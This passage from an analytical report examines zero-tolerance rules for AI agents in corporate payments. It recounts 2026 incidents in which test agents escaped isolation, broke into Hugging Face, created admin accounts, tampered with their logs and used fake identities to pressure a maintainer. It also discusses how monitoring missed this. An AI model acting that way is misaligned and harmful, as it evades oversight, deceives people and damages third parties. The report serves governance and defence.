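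7. Decide on a restart. The finance director decides in writing whether the agent may resume, and with which permissions.

A response is most likely to stall at classification, because the early evidence is usually ambiguous. At 10:20 the change could still be the work of a careless administrator. OpenAI's *The Hugging Face incident and the road ahead* (2026) describes a rule for such cases, which the company adopted after its own incident. For the most severe alerts, responders should pause the activity unless they can confirm within 30 minutes that the alarm is false.

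The manufacturer can check whether such a rule makes sense for its own agent. Pausing is worthwhile when q·L > c, where q is the chance that an alarm is real, L is the further loss if the agent carries on, and c is the cost of a pause. The payment system halts the agent at a running total of £20,000, so L is about £20,000. If a pause costs £300 in staff time and late payments, it is worthwhile whenever q exceeds 1.5%, so the company should pause even if 49 in 50 alarms are false.

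Stopping an agent and revoking its access are separate steps because a halted agent's credentials still work for anyone else who holds them. In OpenAI's incident, agents running on a different model found and reused access that earlier agents had left behind. OpenAI's technical report says responders also removed 22 administrator accounts that the models had created. Those accounts would have kept working if responders had suspended only the original credentials.

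Investigators need records that the agent could not access. *OpenAI, independent firms publish reports on rogue AI attack on Hugging Face* (Forlini, 2026) reports that METR and Redwood Research, a nonprofit that studies how to control AI systems, found that the agents in that attack had run a large project to tamper with the logs of their own actions. Staff should also save evidence before they repair anything, since rebuilding a damaged system can erase evidence of the cause.

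The decision to restart the agent needs the most care, because pressure to resume grows with every day of delay. Closing the route the agent used is not enough if it would look for another. Before the finance director approves the restart, someone should be able to explain why the agent sought access, what would now stop it from using any other password it finds, and who tested that safeguard. The agent could also return in stages, at first drafting payments without releasing them.

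### Exceptions

The manufacturer's statement lets the chief risk officer grant written exceptions that last up to 30 days. Suppose the manufacturer cannot record approvals for payments above £5,000 for ten days while it replaces its approval software. The chief risk officer signs an exception that lets the invoice agent release these payments to six named suppliers until 14 March if a clerk phones a manager about each one. The phone call is a substitute control, which replaces some of the protection that the exception removes. Engineers enter the exception in the enforcement point with its end date so that it lapses automatically.

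A critic can object that a rule with exceptions is not zero tolerance. If the company may depart from the rule whenever keeping it is inconvenient, it tolerates violations but no longer calls them that.

The reply is that payments under an exception comply with the amended rule, and the agent can still violate that rule, for example by paying a seventh supplier. Letting ambulances pass red lights does not mean a town accepts that other drivers will do so.

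This reply is sound only if the company cannot use exceptions to hide violations. The statement requires approval before the action, because a manager who could sign afterwards could turn any violation into an exception. Exceptions also have to be temporary. A 30-day exception that the chief risk officer has renewed 12 times is a new rule, and the board should debate it as one. If 3,000 of the month's 20,000 payments went out under exceptions, a report of zero violations doesn't show whether those 15% followed the original rule, so the board needs the number of payments made under exceptions as well as the number of violations.

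The manufacturer could reasonably allow no exceptions to the logging requirement, since staff need the records to check whether the agent kept to the terms of any exceptions to other rules.

### OpenAI and Hugging Face

In July 2026, AI agents that OpenAI was testing for hacking ability got past the isolation meant to keep them off the internet. They broke into the systems of Hugging Face, which runs a platform where developers share AI models and datasets, and into some of OpenAI's own. OpenAI's two accounts of the incident show a series of decisions that began weeks earlier.

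| Date | What staff had noticed | What they did |
|---|---|---|
| Late May | An internal team saw an agent using an improvised message board, and some forbidden internet access. | Training and testing continued. |
| 27 June | A monitoring tool raised an alarm. Responders traced the activity to a hacking test whose agents were using a message board. | On-call staff advised that stopping the test was not required. |
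| 5 July | After an outage, responders found that someone had gained administrator access to an internal system. | They opened an incident, took the system offline and revoked the agents' credentials. |
| 7 July | Staff had rebuilt the system and blocked the weaknesses they knew of. | They resumed the hacking tests. |
| 19 July | An alarm flagged unusual account activity. | They began stopping the tests. |
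| 20 July | Evidence linked the agents to a break-in that Hugging Face had announced on 16 July. | They told Hugging Face and blocked the test from running at all. |
| 23–29 July | Staff traced the remaining uses of the models involved. | They shut down the model family, including a last version found on 29 July. |

The 27 June decision came two weeks before the break-in, which lasted from 11 to 13 July. The on-call staff may have expected strange traffic from a hacking test. But OpenAI had not enabled communication between these agents, so when the responders traced the activity to a message board, they had found a bypass. If a rule had required them to stop the run after any such finding, they would not have had to judge whether this one was serious enough to stop it.

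The restart on 7 July went wrong for a different reason. The leaders in charge of the response did not know about the message board or understand its significance, although an internal team had seen it in May and responders had traced it in June. They treated the incident as a system compromise and repaired the system. The agents were still inclined to work around their limits, and on 8 July agents reached the internet again by another route.

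The next alarm came after another eleven days. Forlini points out that OpenAI did not know its agents had breached Hugging Face until about a week later. On 17 July, the day after Hugging Face's announcement, OpenAI contacted Hugging Face as a customer to ask whether its own data was affected.

OpenAI had software that monitored the written reasoning of many of its models, but had not run it on these tests. The company estimates that the software's current version would have alerted security staff more than a day before the break-in. That estimate benefits from hindsight, because OpenAI improved its monitoring after the incident using what it learned about this kind of behaviour.

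OpenAI invited outsiders to investigate. METR (2026) reports that two of its staff and one from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI, focusing mostly on 7 to 13 July. Their independent account covers the week of the attack well, but most of the decisions in the table fall outside that week. The public depends largely on OpenAI for information about those decisions, and the company says it is still reviewing how its staff handled the early signs. Axios' *OpenAI saw warning signs weeks before Hugging Face breach* reports that Alabama's attorney general sent OpenAI a subpoena in August.

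OpenAI is now writing down much of what was missing. Its plan sets out which behaviours staff must escalate, which teams must respond, who may stop a run and who may approve restarting it. OpenAI is also working on software that alerts people and would end a test if they do not respond.

### The UK AI Security Institute

AISI contained its own incident much faster. It had run a hacking exercise 122 times across seven models. On the morning of 28 July, security monitoring flagged data leaving a test system through a network that disguises the origin of traffic. Staff began reviewing the agent's activity within minutes and found that it had proposed a malicious change to a real open-source project. According to AISI's *Incident Report*, staff ended every run and isolated the machines within an hour of the alarm. They also disabled internal access to the most capable models.

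The later review found 19 unsanctioned actions in 10 of the runs. Anthropic's Mythos 5 took 17 of them, in nine of its 43 runs (21%), and OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol took two, in one of its 35 runs. In the worst case, the agent invented several identities and used them to press the project's maintainer to accept the code, but the maintainer refused. AISI has found no resulting harm, but acknowledges that in several cases harm was only narrowly avoided and that avoiding it depended on human vigilance.

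An hour is a good response time, but the activity had begun on 25 July. An agent can do damage until someone detects the activity and responds, and here detection took up to three days. AISI's monitoring checked for unusual traffic in general and was not designed to follow the exercise in real time. Real-time monitoring might have caught the behaviour sooner.

AISI had given these agents open internet access so that they could download tools, so they did not break out of anything. It had judged the risk acceptable with earlier models, and admits that "we did not revisit that judgment quickly enough as capabilities advanced". In effect, this access was a standing exception with no end date. The manufacturer could avoid the same mistake by making every exception expire on a fixed date and whenever the agent's model changes. AISI now requires staff to justify internet access instead of granting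 it by default.

### Would a zero-tolerance statement have covered these cases?

Both incidents happened in tests where the organisations had reduced safeguards to measure the most that the models could do. AISI had switched off the developers' filters against hacking. OpenAI's agents ran without the filters, instructions and automatic reviews that surround its public products. OpenAI later repeated the test with ChatGPT's normal software and instructions, and found that the models' tendency to compromise its infrastructure could fall more than a hundredfold. The incidents are therefore poor evidence of how often an invoice agent would do such things, but better evidence about how organisations respond, since any company can fail to pass an early warning from one team to another.

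A statement like the manufacturer's might not have applied to either organisation, because it covers agents that can act in the company's payment, supplier or email systems. An agent in an isolated test cannot act in those systems unless the isolation fails. A company that runs such tests should define the statement's scope by what an agent could reach if its isolation failed.

Under that scope, OpenAI's agents clearly committed policy bypasses and privilege escalations, and completed them, because they used internet access that their tests denied them and took over administrator accounts. An exception for the missing safeguards would not have excused them, because permission to run a test without filters does not cover breaking into another company. Writing that exception might still have helped if the form had required a substitute control. The obvious choice was live monitoring, which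 neither organisation had on these tests.

AISI's case is harder because the institute had allowed internet access and had not told the agents to avoid deceiving people, so there may have been no written rule to bypass. If a task grant had allowed internet access only for downloading tools, the same conduct would have counted as privilege escalation. The malicious code was only an attempted violation because the maintainer rejected it, but the fake accounts and the messages to real people took effect. Without a written grant, staff would have had to argue afterwards about whether the agent had done anything forbidden.

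### Reporting to the authorities

California and New York have laws that require developers of the largest AI models to report some incidents to the state. AGORA, an online collection of AI laws, reproduces the Californian text in *California SB 53 September 2025* (2025). The table compares it with the New York State Legislature's *Responsible AI Safety and Education (RAISE) Act*. The RAISE Act takes effect on 1 January 2027, according to *New York Finalizes RAISE Act for Frontier AI Models*, a client alert from the law firm Wiley.

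| | California (SB 53) | New York (RAISE Act) |
|---|---|---|
| Ordinary deadline | 15 days | 72 hours |
| When the clock starts | When the developer discovers the incident | When the developer determines that an incident occurred, or has facts that support a reasonable belief that it did |
| If there is an imminent risk of death or serious injury | 24 hours, to a suitable authority such as the police | The same |
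| Who receives the ordinary report | Office of Emergency Services | An office in the Department of Financial Services |

New York's wording makes it harder for a developer to delay a report by putting off its own conclusion. In New York, a large developer that fails to report faces a penalty of up to $1 million for a first violation and up to $3 million for each later one.

Both laws apply to models trained with more than 10²⁶ calculations, and both require reports only of a "critical safety incident", which they define identically. There are four kinds:

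- someone gains access to a model's weights (the numbers that training sets), alters them or steals them without authority, and death or bodily injury results
- a catastrophic risk comes about and causes harm, meaning a single incident that contributes to more than 50 deaths or serious injuries, or to over $1 billion in damage
- a developer loses control of a model, causing death or bodily injury
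- a model deceives its developer to subvert the developer's controls or monitoring, outside a test designed to elicit this, in a way that shows a materially greater catastrophic risk

Nobody was hurt in the Hugging Face incident, so only the fourth kind could apply. In *When Reporting an AI Security Incident Is Not Mandatory*, Arnold and Llerena (2026) doubted in July that it did. The public did not yet know whether the agents had tried to hide their actions, and the break-in's limited losses fell far short of mass casualties. Mission Local reported that a Californian emergency services official told a legislative hearing on 10 August that the incident "did not meet the threshold".

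The accounts published on 26 August strengthen one part of the case for a duty to report, because they describe agents tampering with records to hide that they had cheated. That looks much more like deception of the developer. Whether the agents' conduct also meets the requirement of a greater catastrophic risk is still arguable. AISI's incident is even less likely to qualify, because the agent deceived outsiders and the definition counts only deception of the developer.

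Arnold and Llerena object that a developer often cannot tell whether an incident shows deception or greater risk until someone has investigated, and a report is supposed to prompt that investigation. They would base the duty to report on whether an event is unexpected, reveals advanced abilities in a dangerous field or exposes a failure of safeguards. A wider duty would lead to more reports of minor incidents, but each would take little effort because these laws require little more than a date and a short description. OpenAI, which disclosed the incident voluntarily on 21 July, has since asked California to strengthen its law, according to The Next Web's *OpenAI wants California to toughen the AI law it once fought*.

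Neither law covers the manufacturer, which does not train models. If its agent exposed personal data, British data protection law would normally give the company 72 hours to notify the regulator. Most violations of the company's statement would trigger no outside report, so the board has to get its information from staff.

### Two alternatives that plan for failure

Some fields start from the assumption that systems will fail and set limits on the failure. Engineers who run large online services use an error budget, an idea that Google popularised. They choose a target for reliability, and whatever it leaves over is the amount of failure they permit. For a target s and N operations, the budget is

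(1 − s)·N

If the manufacturer wants 99.9% of its 20,000 monthly payments to be correct, its error budget is 20 wrong payments a month. Until the budget runs out, engineers may freely change the agent's model, instructions and tools. After that, they may make only repairs until the error rate recovers. This settles a recurring quarrel between people who want new features and those who want stability, because both agreed to the number beforehand. One of Google's published policies also requires an investigation when a single incident uses more than a fifth of four weeks' budget, which here would mean five or more wrong payments from the same cause.

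An error budget works well for frequent, small and similar failures but is poorly suited to a fraudster's attacks. It counts a £5 mistake and a £5,000 theft alike, and a freeze on changes does not stop an outsider who has found a way in. It also permits some failures in advance, so a company cannot use one for a category in which it has declared zero tolerance.

UK financial regulators take a different approach. Under rules that came into force in March 2022, banks, insurers and some other firms must identify their important business services and set an impact tolerance for each. This is the maximum tolerable disruption to the service, measured in time and, where useful, by other figures such as the number of customers affected. Firms must assume that a disruption has happened and test whether they could stay within the limit in severe but plausible scenarios. Since March 2025, they have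 had to be able to stay within it.

An impact tolerance limits how long a service may be disrupted, so it permits no violations. The table lists where each approach might help with AI agents.

| Category | Error budget | Impact tolerance |
|---|---|---|
| Policy bypass | Suits minor rules, such as a style guide for payment reminders | Little use, since most bypasses interrupt no service |
| Privilege escalation | Unsuitable, because a single escalation can open many systems | Sets how long the company can manage without the agent while staff revoke access and investigate |
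| Unaudited operation | Suits short logging gaps in low-risk work | Sets how long the agent can stay stopped while the log is down |

An impact tolerance can make zero tolerance easier to keep, because the finance director then knows how long the agent can stay off. Suppose the manufacturer decides that no invoice may wait more than five working days. About 1,000 invoices arrive each working day, and four clerks can together pay 400 a day by hand. If the clerks take the oldest first, then after T days they have paid everything that arrived in the first 0.4T days, and the oldest unpaid invoice has waited 0.6T days. That wait reaches the five-day limit when T is about 8.3. The investigators therefore have eight working days, or five if no clerks are available, before anyone has a business reason to hurry the restart. This assumes that the agent can clear the backlog quickly when it returns.

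## How zero-tolerance rules change people's behaviour

The manufacturer can respond to a violation only after software raises an alarm or a person reports a problem, and a strict rule may make people less willing to report. Hardly any research has measured how staff behave after their employer declares zero tolerance for violations by AI agents, so the closest evidence comes from building sites, schools, aid agencies and roads.

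### Building sites

Many large British construction contractors promote safety programmes with names such as "Zero Harm" and "Target Zero". In *Exploring 'Zero Target' safety programmes in the UK construction industry*, Sherratt (2014) pointed out that these programmes may strengthen some workers' commitment to safety, while others disengage because they consider the goal unattainable in a dangerous industry.

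Sherratt and Dainty's *UK construction safety* (2017) uses four years of official accident data to compare contractors with and without a zero-harm policy. According to Neucom's *Observations on Zero Harm, and the Management of Health & Safety* (2020), a critique by a firm that investigates industrial accidents, the study covered 20 of the largest contractors by turnover and sorted them based on their websites.

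| | Nine firms with a zero policy | Eleven firms without one |
|---|---|---|
| Deaths | 4 | 0 |
| Serious injuries | 214 | 135 |
| Deaths and serious injuries per £1 billion of turnover | 7 | 6 |

Sherratt and Dainty concluded that a zero policy appeared to raise the likelihood of a serious accident slightly, and urged caution. Their caution is justified because chance alone would produce a gap this large about one time in six, if accidents happen independently and the rounded rates are accurate. Turnover is also a crude measure of exposure to danger. A firm that digs tunnels will injure more people per pound of turnover than one that fits out offices, and may adopt a zero policy for that reason. Hidden accidents are unlikely to explain the gap, since they would make the firms with zero policies look safer.

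Neucom objects that a contractor's website cannot show what happens on its sites. It believes that three of the four deaths involved one contractor, Laing O'Rourke, whose board had signed up to a zero programme that many of its sites probably did not follow. Moving that firm to the other group would leave one death among the firms with zero policies and three among the rest. But Neucom relies partly on the firm's poor safety record to argue that the policy was not real, and almost any policy would look good if researchers could reclassify the adopters who did badly. A company deciding whether to issue a zero statement also needs to know how often such statements are not put into practice. According to Neucom, the safety director of one major contractor described the company's version of zero harm as "window dressing for clients".

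The study is therefore weak evidence that zero policies make sites more dangerous, and slightly stronger evidence that these policies do not make sites much safer.

### Schools

American schools widely adopted zero tolerance in the early 1990s, borrowing the term from drug enforcement. Schools with such a policy apply a fixed and usually severe penalty whatever the circumstances. In one case, a 10-year-old girl found a small knife that her mother had packed in her lunchbox for cutting an apple. She immediately handed it to her teacher, but the school expelled her for possessing a weapon.

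*Are Zero Tolerance Policies Effective in the Schools?*, a 2008 research review by an American Psychological Association task force, found no evidence that zero tolerance had made discipline more consistent. Suspension and expulsion rates varied widely between schools, and the schools' characteristics and staff seemed to explain this as much as pupils' behaviour did. Schools that suspended or expelled more pupils had worse ratings for school climate and lower academic achievement, even after researchers allowed for differences such as family income. Suspended pupils tended to misbehave more afterwards. Black pupils were two to three times as likely as white pupils to be suspended or expelled, and neither poverty nor worse behaviour accounted for the gap.

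The task force acknowledged that few studies had tested zero tolerance directly. Most of the evidence concerns suspension and expulsion in general, and much of it is correlational. A school with serious disorder would probably suspend more pupils and have a worse climate under any policy.

The finding on consistency is still a warning for companies, because a fixed penalty seems to leave staff with discretion earlier, when they decide whether something counts as an offence. At the manufacturer, a security analyst makes that decision.

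The task force did not recommend abolishing zero tolerance. It advised schools to define each offence carefully, reserve automatic removal for the gravest acts and match other penalties to the seriousness of the offence. Under the manufacturer's statement, by contrast, the security team must withdraw a permission within an hour whether the agent has changed a supplier's bank details or sent a reminder in the wrong style. Overreacting does less harm than it would in a school, though, because the finance director can restore an agent's permission the same afternoon.

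### Foreign aid

The evidence that strict rules discourage reporting comes mainly from foreign aid. Francesco De Simone and Nils Taxell interviewed staff at government aid agencies and development banks for *Donors and "zero tolerance for corruption"* (2014), a brief from U4, a Norwegian anti-corruption centre. Agency staff told them that zero-tolerance policies could deter colleagues, contractors and aid recipients from reporting corruption. The brief does not count unreported cases, so it is evidence only of what experienced staff believed.

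The OECD's *Unpacking the Zero Tolerance to Corruption Principle* (2025) gives three reasons people may not report corruption: they fear for their reputation, they fear reprisals, or they expect a report to close a programme they think is worthwhile. The third reason could keep an honest employee from reporting.

Strict rules can also lead managers to abandon useful work. In 2016 donors suspended aid to Mozambique's government after learning that it had concealed large loans. The OECD puts the cost of the resulting economic crisis at nearly $11 billion, almost a year of the country's output, although the hidden debts would presumably have caused some of that damage anyway. In March 2023 donors discovered widespread theft of food aid in Ethiopia and halted deliveries, first to the Tigray region and later nationwide. The OECD links the halt to nearly 1,400 deaths.

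Donors do not apply the rule evenly either. In the corruption cases that U4 (2014) discussed, donors were much more likely to respond clearly when a case was too large and public to ignore. Investigating every small case can cost more than the contract is worth, so the development banks require field staff to report every case to a central office, which decides which ones to pursue. The manufacturer could similarly withdraw the permission after every violation but save long investigations for the serious ones.

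Despite these problems, De Simone and Taxell advised donors to keep the zero-tolerance policy, because their interviewees thought it deterred corruption and made senior leaders' position clear. The OECD would apply zero tolerance to inaction, so that donors investigate every credible allegation and respond proportionately. It considers zero tolerance for the risk of corruption unworkable, because such a rule would make aid almost impossible to deliver.

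### Roads

Sweden's Vision Zero is the most favourable case. The policy began in 1997 and aimed to eliminate road deaths by 2020, according to the World Economic Forum's *Sweden has a plan to end all traffic accident deaths* (2018). Deaths fell from 541 in 1996 to 270 in 2016. The International Transport Forum's *Road Safety Report 2021* (2021) records 204 deaths in 2020, and Smart City Sweden reports that 2021 was the first year with fewer than 200.

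Sweden's Vision Zero policy has not eliminated road deaths, but it has worked well as a commitment to keep reducing them, partly because officials attached nearer goals to it. The government's target for 2030 is to halve deaths from their 2017–19 average. The Swedish Transport Administration's page *Effects of Vision Zero* explains that officials also track conditions with a proven link to deaths and serious injuries, and review progress at a conference each year.

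Under the policy, Sweden changed its roads as well as its rules for drivers. It built more roundabouts and pedestrian bridges, and separated bicycles from oncoming traffic. These changes make a mistake less likely to kill someone, much as an enforcement point stops a bad request from becoming a bad payment. The target seems to have led Sweden to put money and attention into engineering.

We can't observe how Sweden would have fared without Vision Zero, however, and some of the improvement might have come without a goal of zero. Cars became safer over the same period, and road deaths also fell in many other rich countries. Sweden had also been setting dated, numerical road safety targets since the early 1970s, as Belin notes in a doctoral thesis on the policy.

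### What the evidence supports

The four fields support different claims about how people respond to a zero-tolerance rule.

| Possible response | Best evidence | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
| Staff hide incidents. | Aid | Interviews, with no count of hidden cases |
| Staff relabel incidents as something milder. | None of the four fields | Plausible but unmeasured here |
| Managers abandon useful work. | Aid | Hard to separate the harm of a suspension from the harm of the corruption |
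| Fixed penalties replace judgement about individual cases. | Schools | Mostly correlations |
| Leaders direct money and attention to the problem. | Roads | No comparison with a Sweden without the policy |

Construction adds a test of the overall result, but it cannot show which of these responses produced it.

A company cannot test its own rule by the number of reports alone, because that number can fall when staff stay silent or when monitoring weakens. To check for silence, the company can measure the share of software-detected violations that staff also reported. If that share falls, staff are probably reporting less.

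### The case against risk appetite

*A Futility, Perversity and Jeopardy Critique of 'Risk Appetite'* (Marshall, Ojiako and Chipulu, 2019) criticises the broader practice of stating how much risk an organisation wants. Its three headings come from the economist Albert Hirschman, who used them to classify arguments against social reforms.

On futility, they argue that a risk appetite statement often fails because nobody can measure what it is supposed to limit. A firm can add up only the risks it has anticipated, and managers' own reckless decisions are especially likely to be missing from the total. They cite the British bank HBOS, where they say the head of regulatory risk lost his job after reporting that sales growth was unsustainable.

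Perversity means the limit makes the problem worse. Managers who find the limit unrealistic, or see it as an obstacle to their careers, may start taking risks covertly. They may also tacitly agree that the statement is only for outsiders, as the "window dressing" remark from construction suggests.

The jeopardy argument is that if risk appetite statements fail, senior managers may become less willing to try better-tested methods, such as scenario workshops and computer simulation.

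The paper is theoretical and presents no new data. Its argument about perversity depends heavily on the premise that narcissistic, Machiavellian and psychopathic behaviour is increasing in large companies, particularly in finance. That premise is a doubtful basis for predicting how an accounts department will behave.

A narrow limit can avoid much of the futility problem. The manufacturer, for example, can count unauthorised changes to suppliers' bank details without measuring its total exposure to AI risk. Marshall and colleagues partly accept this, since they see value in detailed tolerances that guide managers' behaviour and conclude that risk appetite is still a valuable tool. A stated limit can also direct spending. VMIA's *Defining your organisation's risk appetite*, guidance from the Australian state of Victoria's insurer, advises managers not to spend money controlling risks the board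 accepts at the expense of controlling risks it does not accept.

This reply works less well against perversity, because staff can find even a narrow rule unrealistic. If a manager takes four days to approve a payment but the supplier will stop deliveries in two, a clerk has a reason to help the agent get around the approval.

### Does refusing AI tools drive people to unapproved ones?

Clinton's claim that refusing requests for agents leads employees to connect them anyway needs independent support, because Anthropic sells agents.

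Unapproved use of AI at work is common. *Detecting Shadow AI* (2026) cites a 2025 global study of 48,000 people in which 44% of employees admitted using AI in ways that broke their employer's policies, and 61% had avoided revealing when they used it. TechRadar's *'Intentionally hide using AI'* reports a survey by the software company PagerDuty in which 66% of office professionals had used AI tools they thought their employer did not permit.

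These figures do not show that refusals caused the unapproved use, which sometimes comes first. Samsung, for example, banned generative AI tools in 2023 after discovering that employees had uploaded sensitive source code to a public chatbot.

Security Magazine reports that in a survey of American desk workers with degrees who had used AI for work in the past year, 28% said they would use it at work even if it were banned. Answers to a hypothetical question are an imperfect guide to behaviour, and some people may not admit that they would break a ban. Still, the result suggests that a ban would leave a large minority using AI without permission.

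*"Game Changer" or "Overenthusiastic Drunk Acquaintance"?* (2025), an interview study of blind and low-vision software professionals, found that some participants secretly used generative AI although their companies prohibited it. Three used it on their personal laptops. One described having to choose between using it secretly and working more slowly. The sample is small, but it shows that a ban can burden some employees much more than others.

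Refusal is not the only cause, because many employees do not know the rules:

- In a May 2026 survey of 1,020 workers, 76% had used AI tools they found themselves, and 41% said their employer had given them no tools, training or guidance, according to HCAMag's *Unsanctioned AI use outpaces employer guidance, data shows*.
- *Uneven Self-Reported AI Use* (2026), a case study of one software organisation, found that 59 of 65 staff either knew of no AI policy or were unclear about its details.
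- Fortune (2026) reports that 78% of executives want to discipline unapproved use, but only 21% of workers recall any warning about AI policy and 34% do not know which tools their employer has approved.

Supplying more AI does not end the problem either. *Companies are bringing in more AI than ever* (Hale, 2026) reports that half of workers use unapproved tools every month. According to MarketingProfs, 59% of the 1,003 employed Americans surveyed in August 2025 used AI tools their employer had not approved, yet 57% said their direct manager knew about the unapproved use and supported it. Journal of Accountancy's *Lurking in the shadows* adds that 93% of the executives and senior managers in that survey used unapproved tools.

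None of these surveys compares similar companies with and without a ban, or follows one company before and after a ban. They mostly concern AI tools in general, not agents connected to company systems. They support the claim that refusal is one cause of unapproved use, alongside unclear rules and poor alternatives, which is a weaker claim than Clinton's. Clinton also writes that most unapproved adoption begins because the approved route is slow, which fits the surveys better.

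Unapproved agents leave a serious gap in the manufacturer's count of violations. If a clerk connects a personal agent to the company's email, every message the agent sends is a violation, because nobody wrote a task grant for it, but the company's logs may record those messages as the clerk's. A quick approval process would remove much of the temptation to use unapproved agents, and a month in which staff could declare them without penalty would help the company find those already in use.

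### Separating the event from the person who reports it

A company can keep zero tolerance for an event without punishing whoever reports it. The incentives are easy to write down. Let a be what an employee expects to lose by reporting a violation, b what they would lose if someone discovered that they had hidden it, and d the chance of discovery. An employee who considers only these losses will report when

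a < d·b

If the company imposes the same penalty whether a violation is reported or discovered, hiding it carries a lower expected penalty unless discovery is certain. The company can fix this by reducing the penalty for reported violations, increasing the penalty for concealed ones or making discovery more likely.

Even if clerks are not penalised for reporting, a stays above zero because the set response takes the agent away. Suppose losing the agent means two days of extra work for the clerks, and they consider the penalty for concealment as bad as 20 days of extra work. They will report only if the chance of discovery is above 10%. If the finance director usually decides on a restart within half a day, the threshold falls to 2.5%. A fast and fair review therefore encourages reporting, much as aid staff would have less reason to stay silent if a report did not close the whole programme.

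Under the World Bank's voluntary disclosure scheme, a contractor that finds and reports misconduct in its own project receives a lighter penalty. De Simone and Taxell warn that such schemes can favour large contractors, which can afford lawyers and compliance programmes, and can give the impression that big companies buy their way out of punishment.

The manufacturer could add a clause such as this invented one to its statement:

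> We respond to every completed violation in the same way, whoever reports it. We do not discipline anyone for a violation that they report within one working day of discovering it, unless they caused it deliberately. Hiding a violation is a disciplinary offence.

Suppose a clerk tells the agent to pay urgent suppliers "whatever it takes", and the agent splits an invoice to avoid an approval. If the clerk reports it that day, the agent loses its permission and the clerk keeps a clean record. The exception for deliberate acts stops fraudsters from escaping punishment by confessing, but it also discourages a clerk who deliberately told the agent to split the invoice from reporting it. A lighter penalty for people who come forward would reduce that problem.

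The manufacturer should also have an internal auditor count the violations instead of the finance director. The director owns the limit and reports the number of violations to the board, so a high count reflects badly on the director. An internal auditor has less reason to describe a bypass as a "configuration fault".

### Agents and their operators

An AI agent has no career to protect, so neither a promise of leniency nor a threat of dismissal will change its behaviour. Agents can still conceal what they do, as the log tampering in the Hugging Face attack showed, but companies have to address that with technical controls.

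The evidence about people applies to the agent's operators. The engineer who configured it, the manager whose department relies on it and the vendor hoping to renew a contract all have something to lose from a bad report, and they may influence what the company counts as a violation. If an agent keeps opening customer files outside its task, an engineer can reduce the count to zero by adding every customer file to the task grant. The agent then behaves as it did before, but with more authorised access. The board should see every expansion of a task grant alongside the number of violations.

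Companies have an advantage over aid donors because they can record every payment through an enforcement point without relying on anyone to report it, whereas bribes rarely leave a record. Under-reporting therefore matters less for rules that software can check than for rules that need judgement, unapproved agents, and early warnings like those that preceded OpenAI's delayed response in July 2026. Such warnings are useful only if the people who notice them pass them on.
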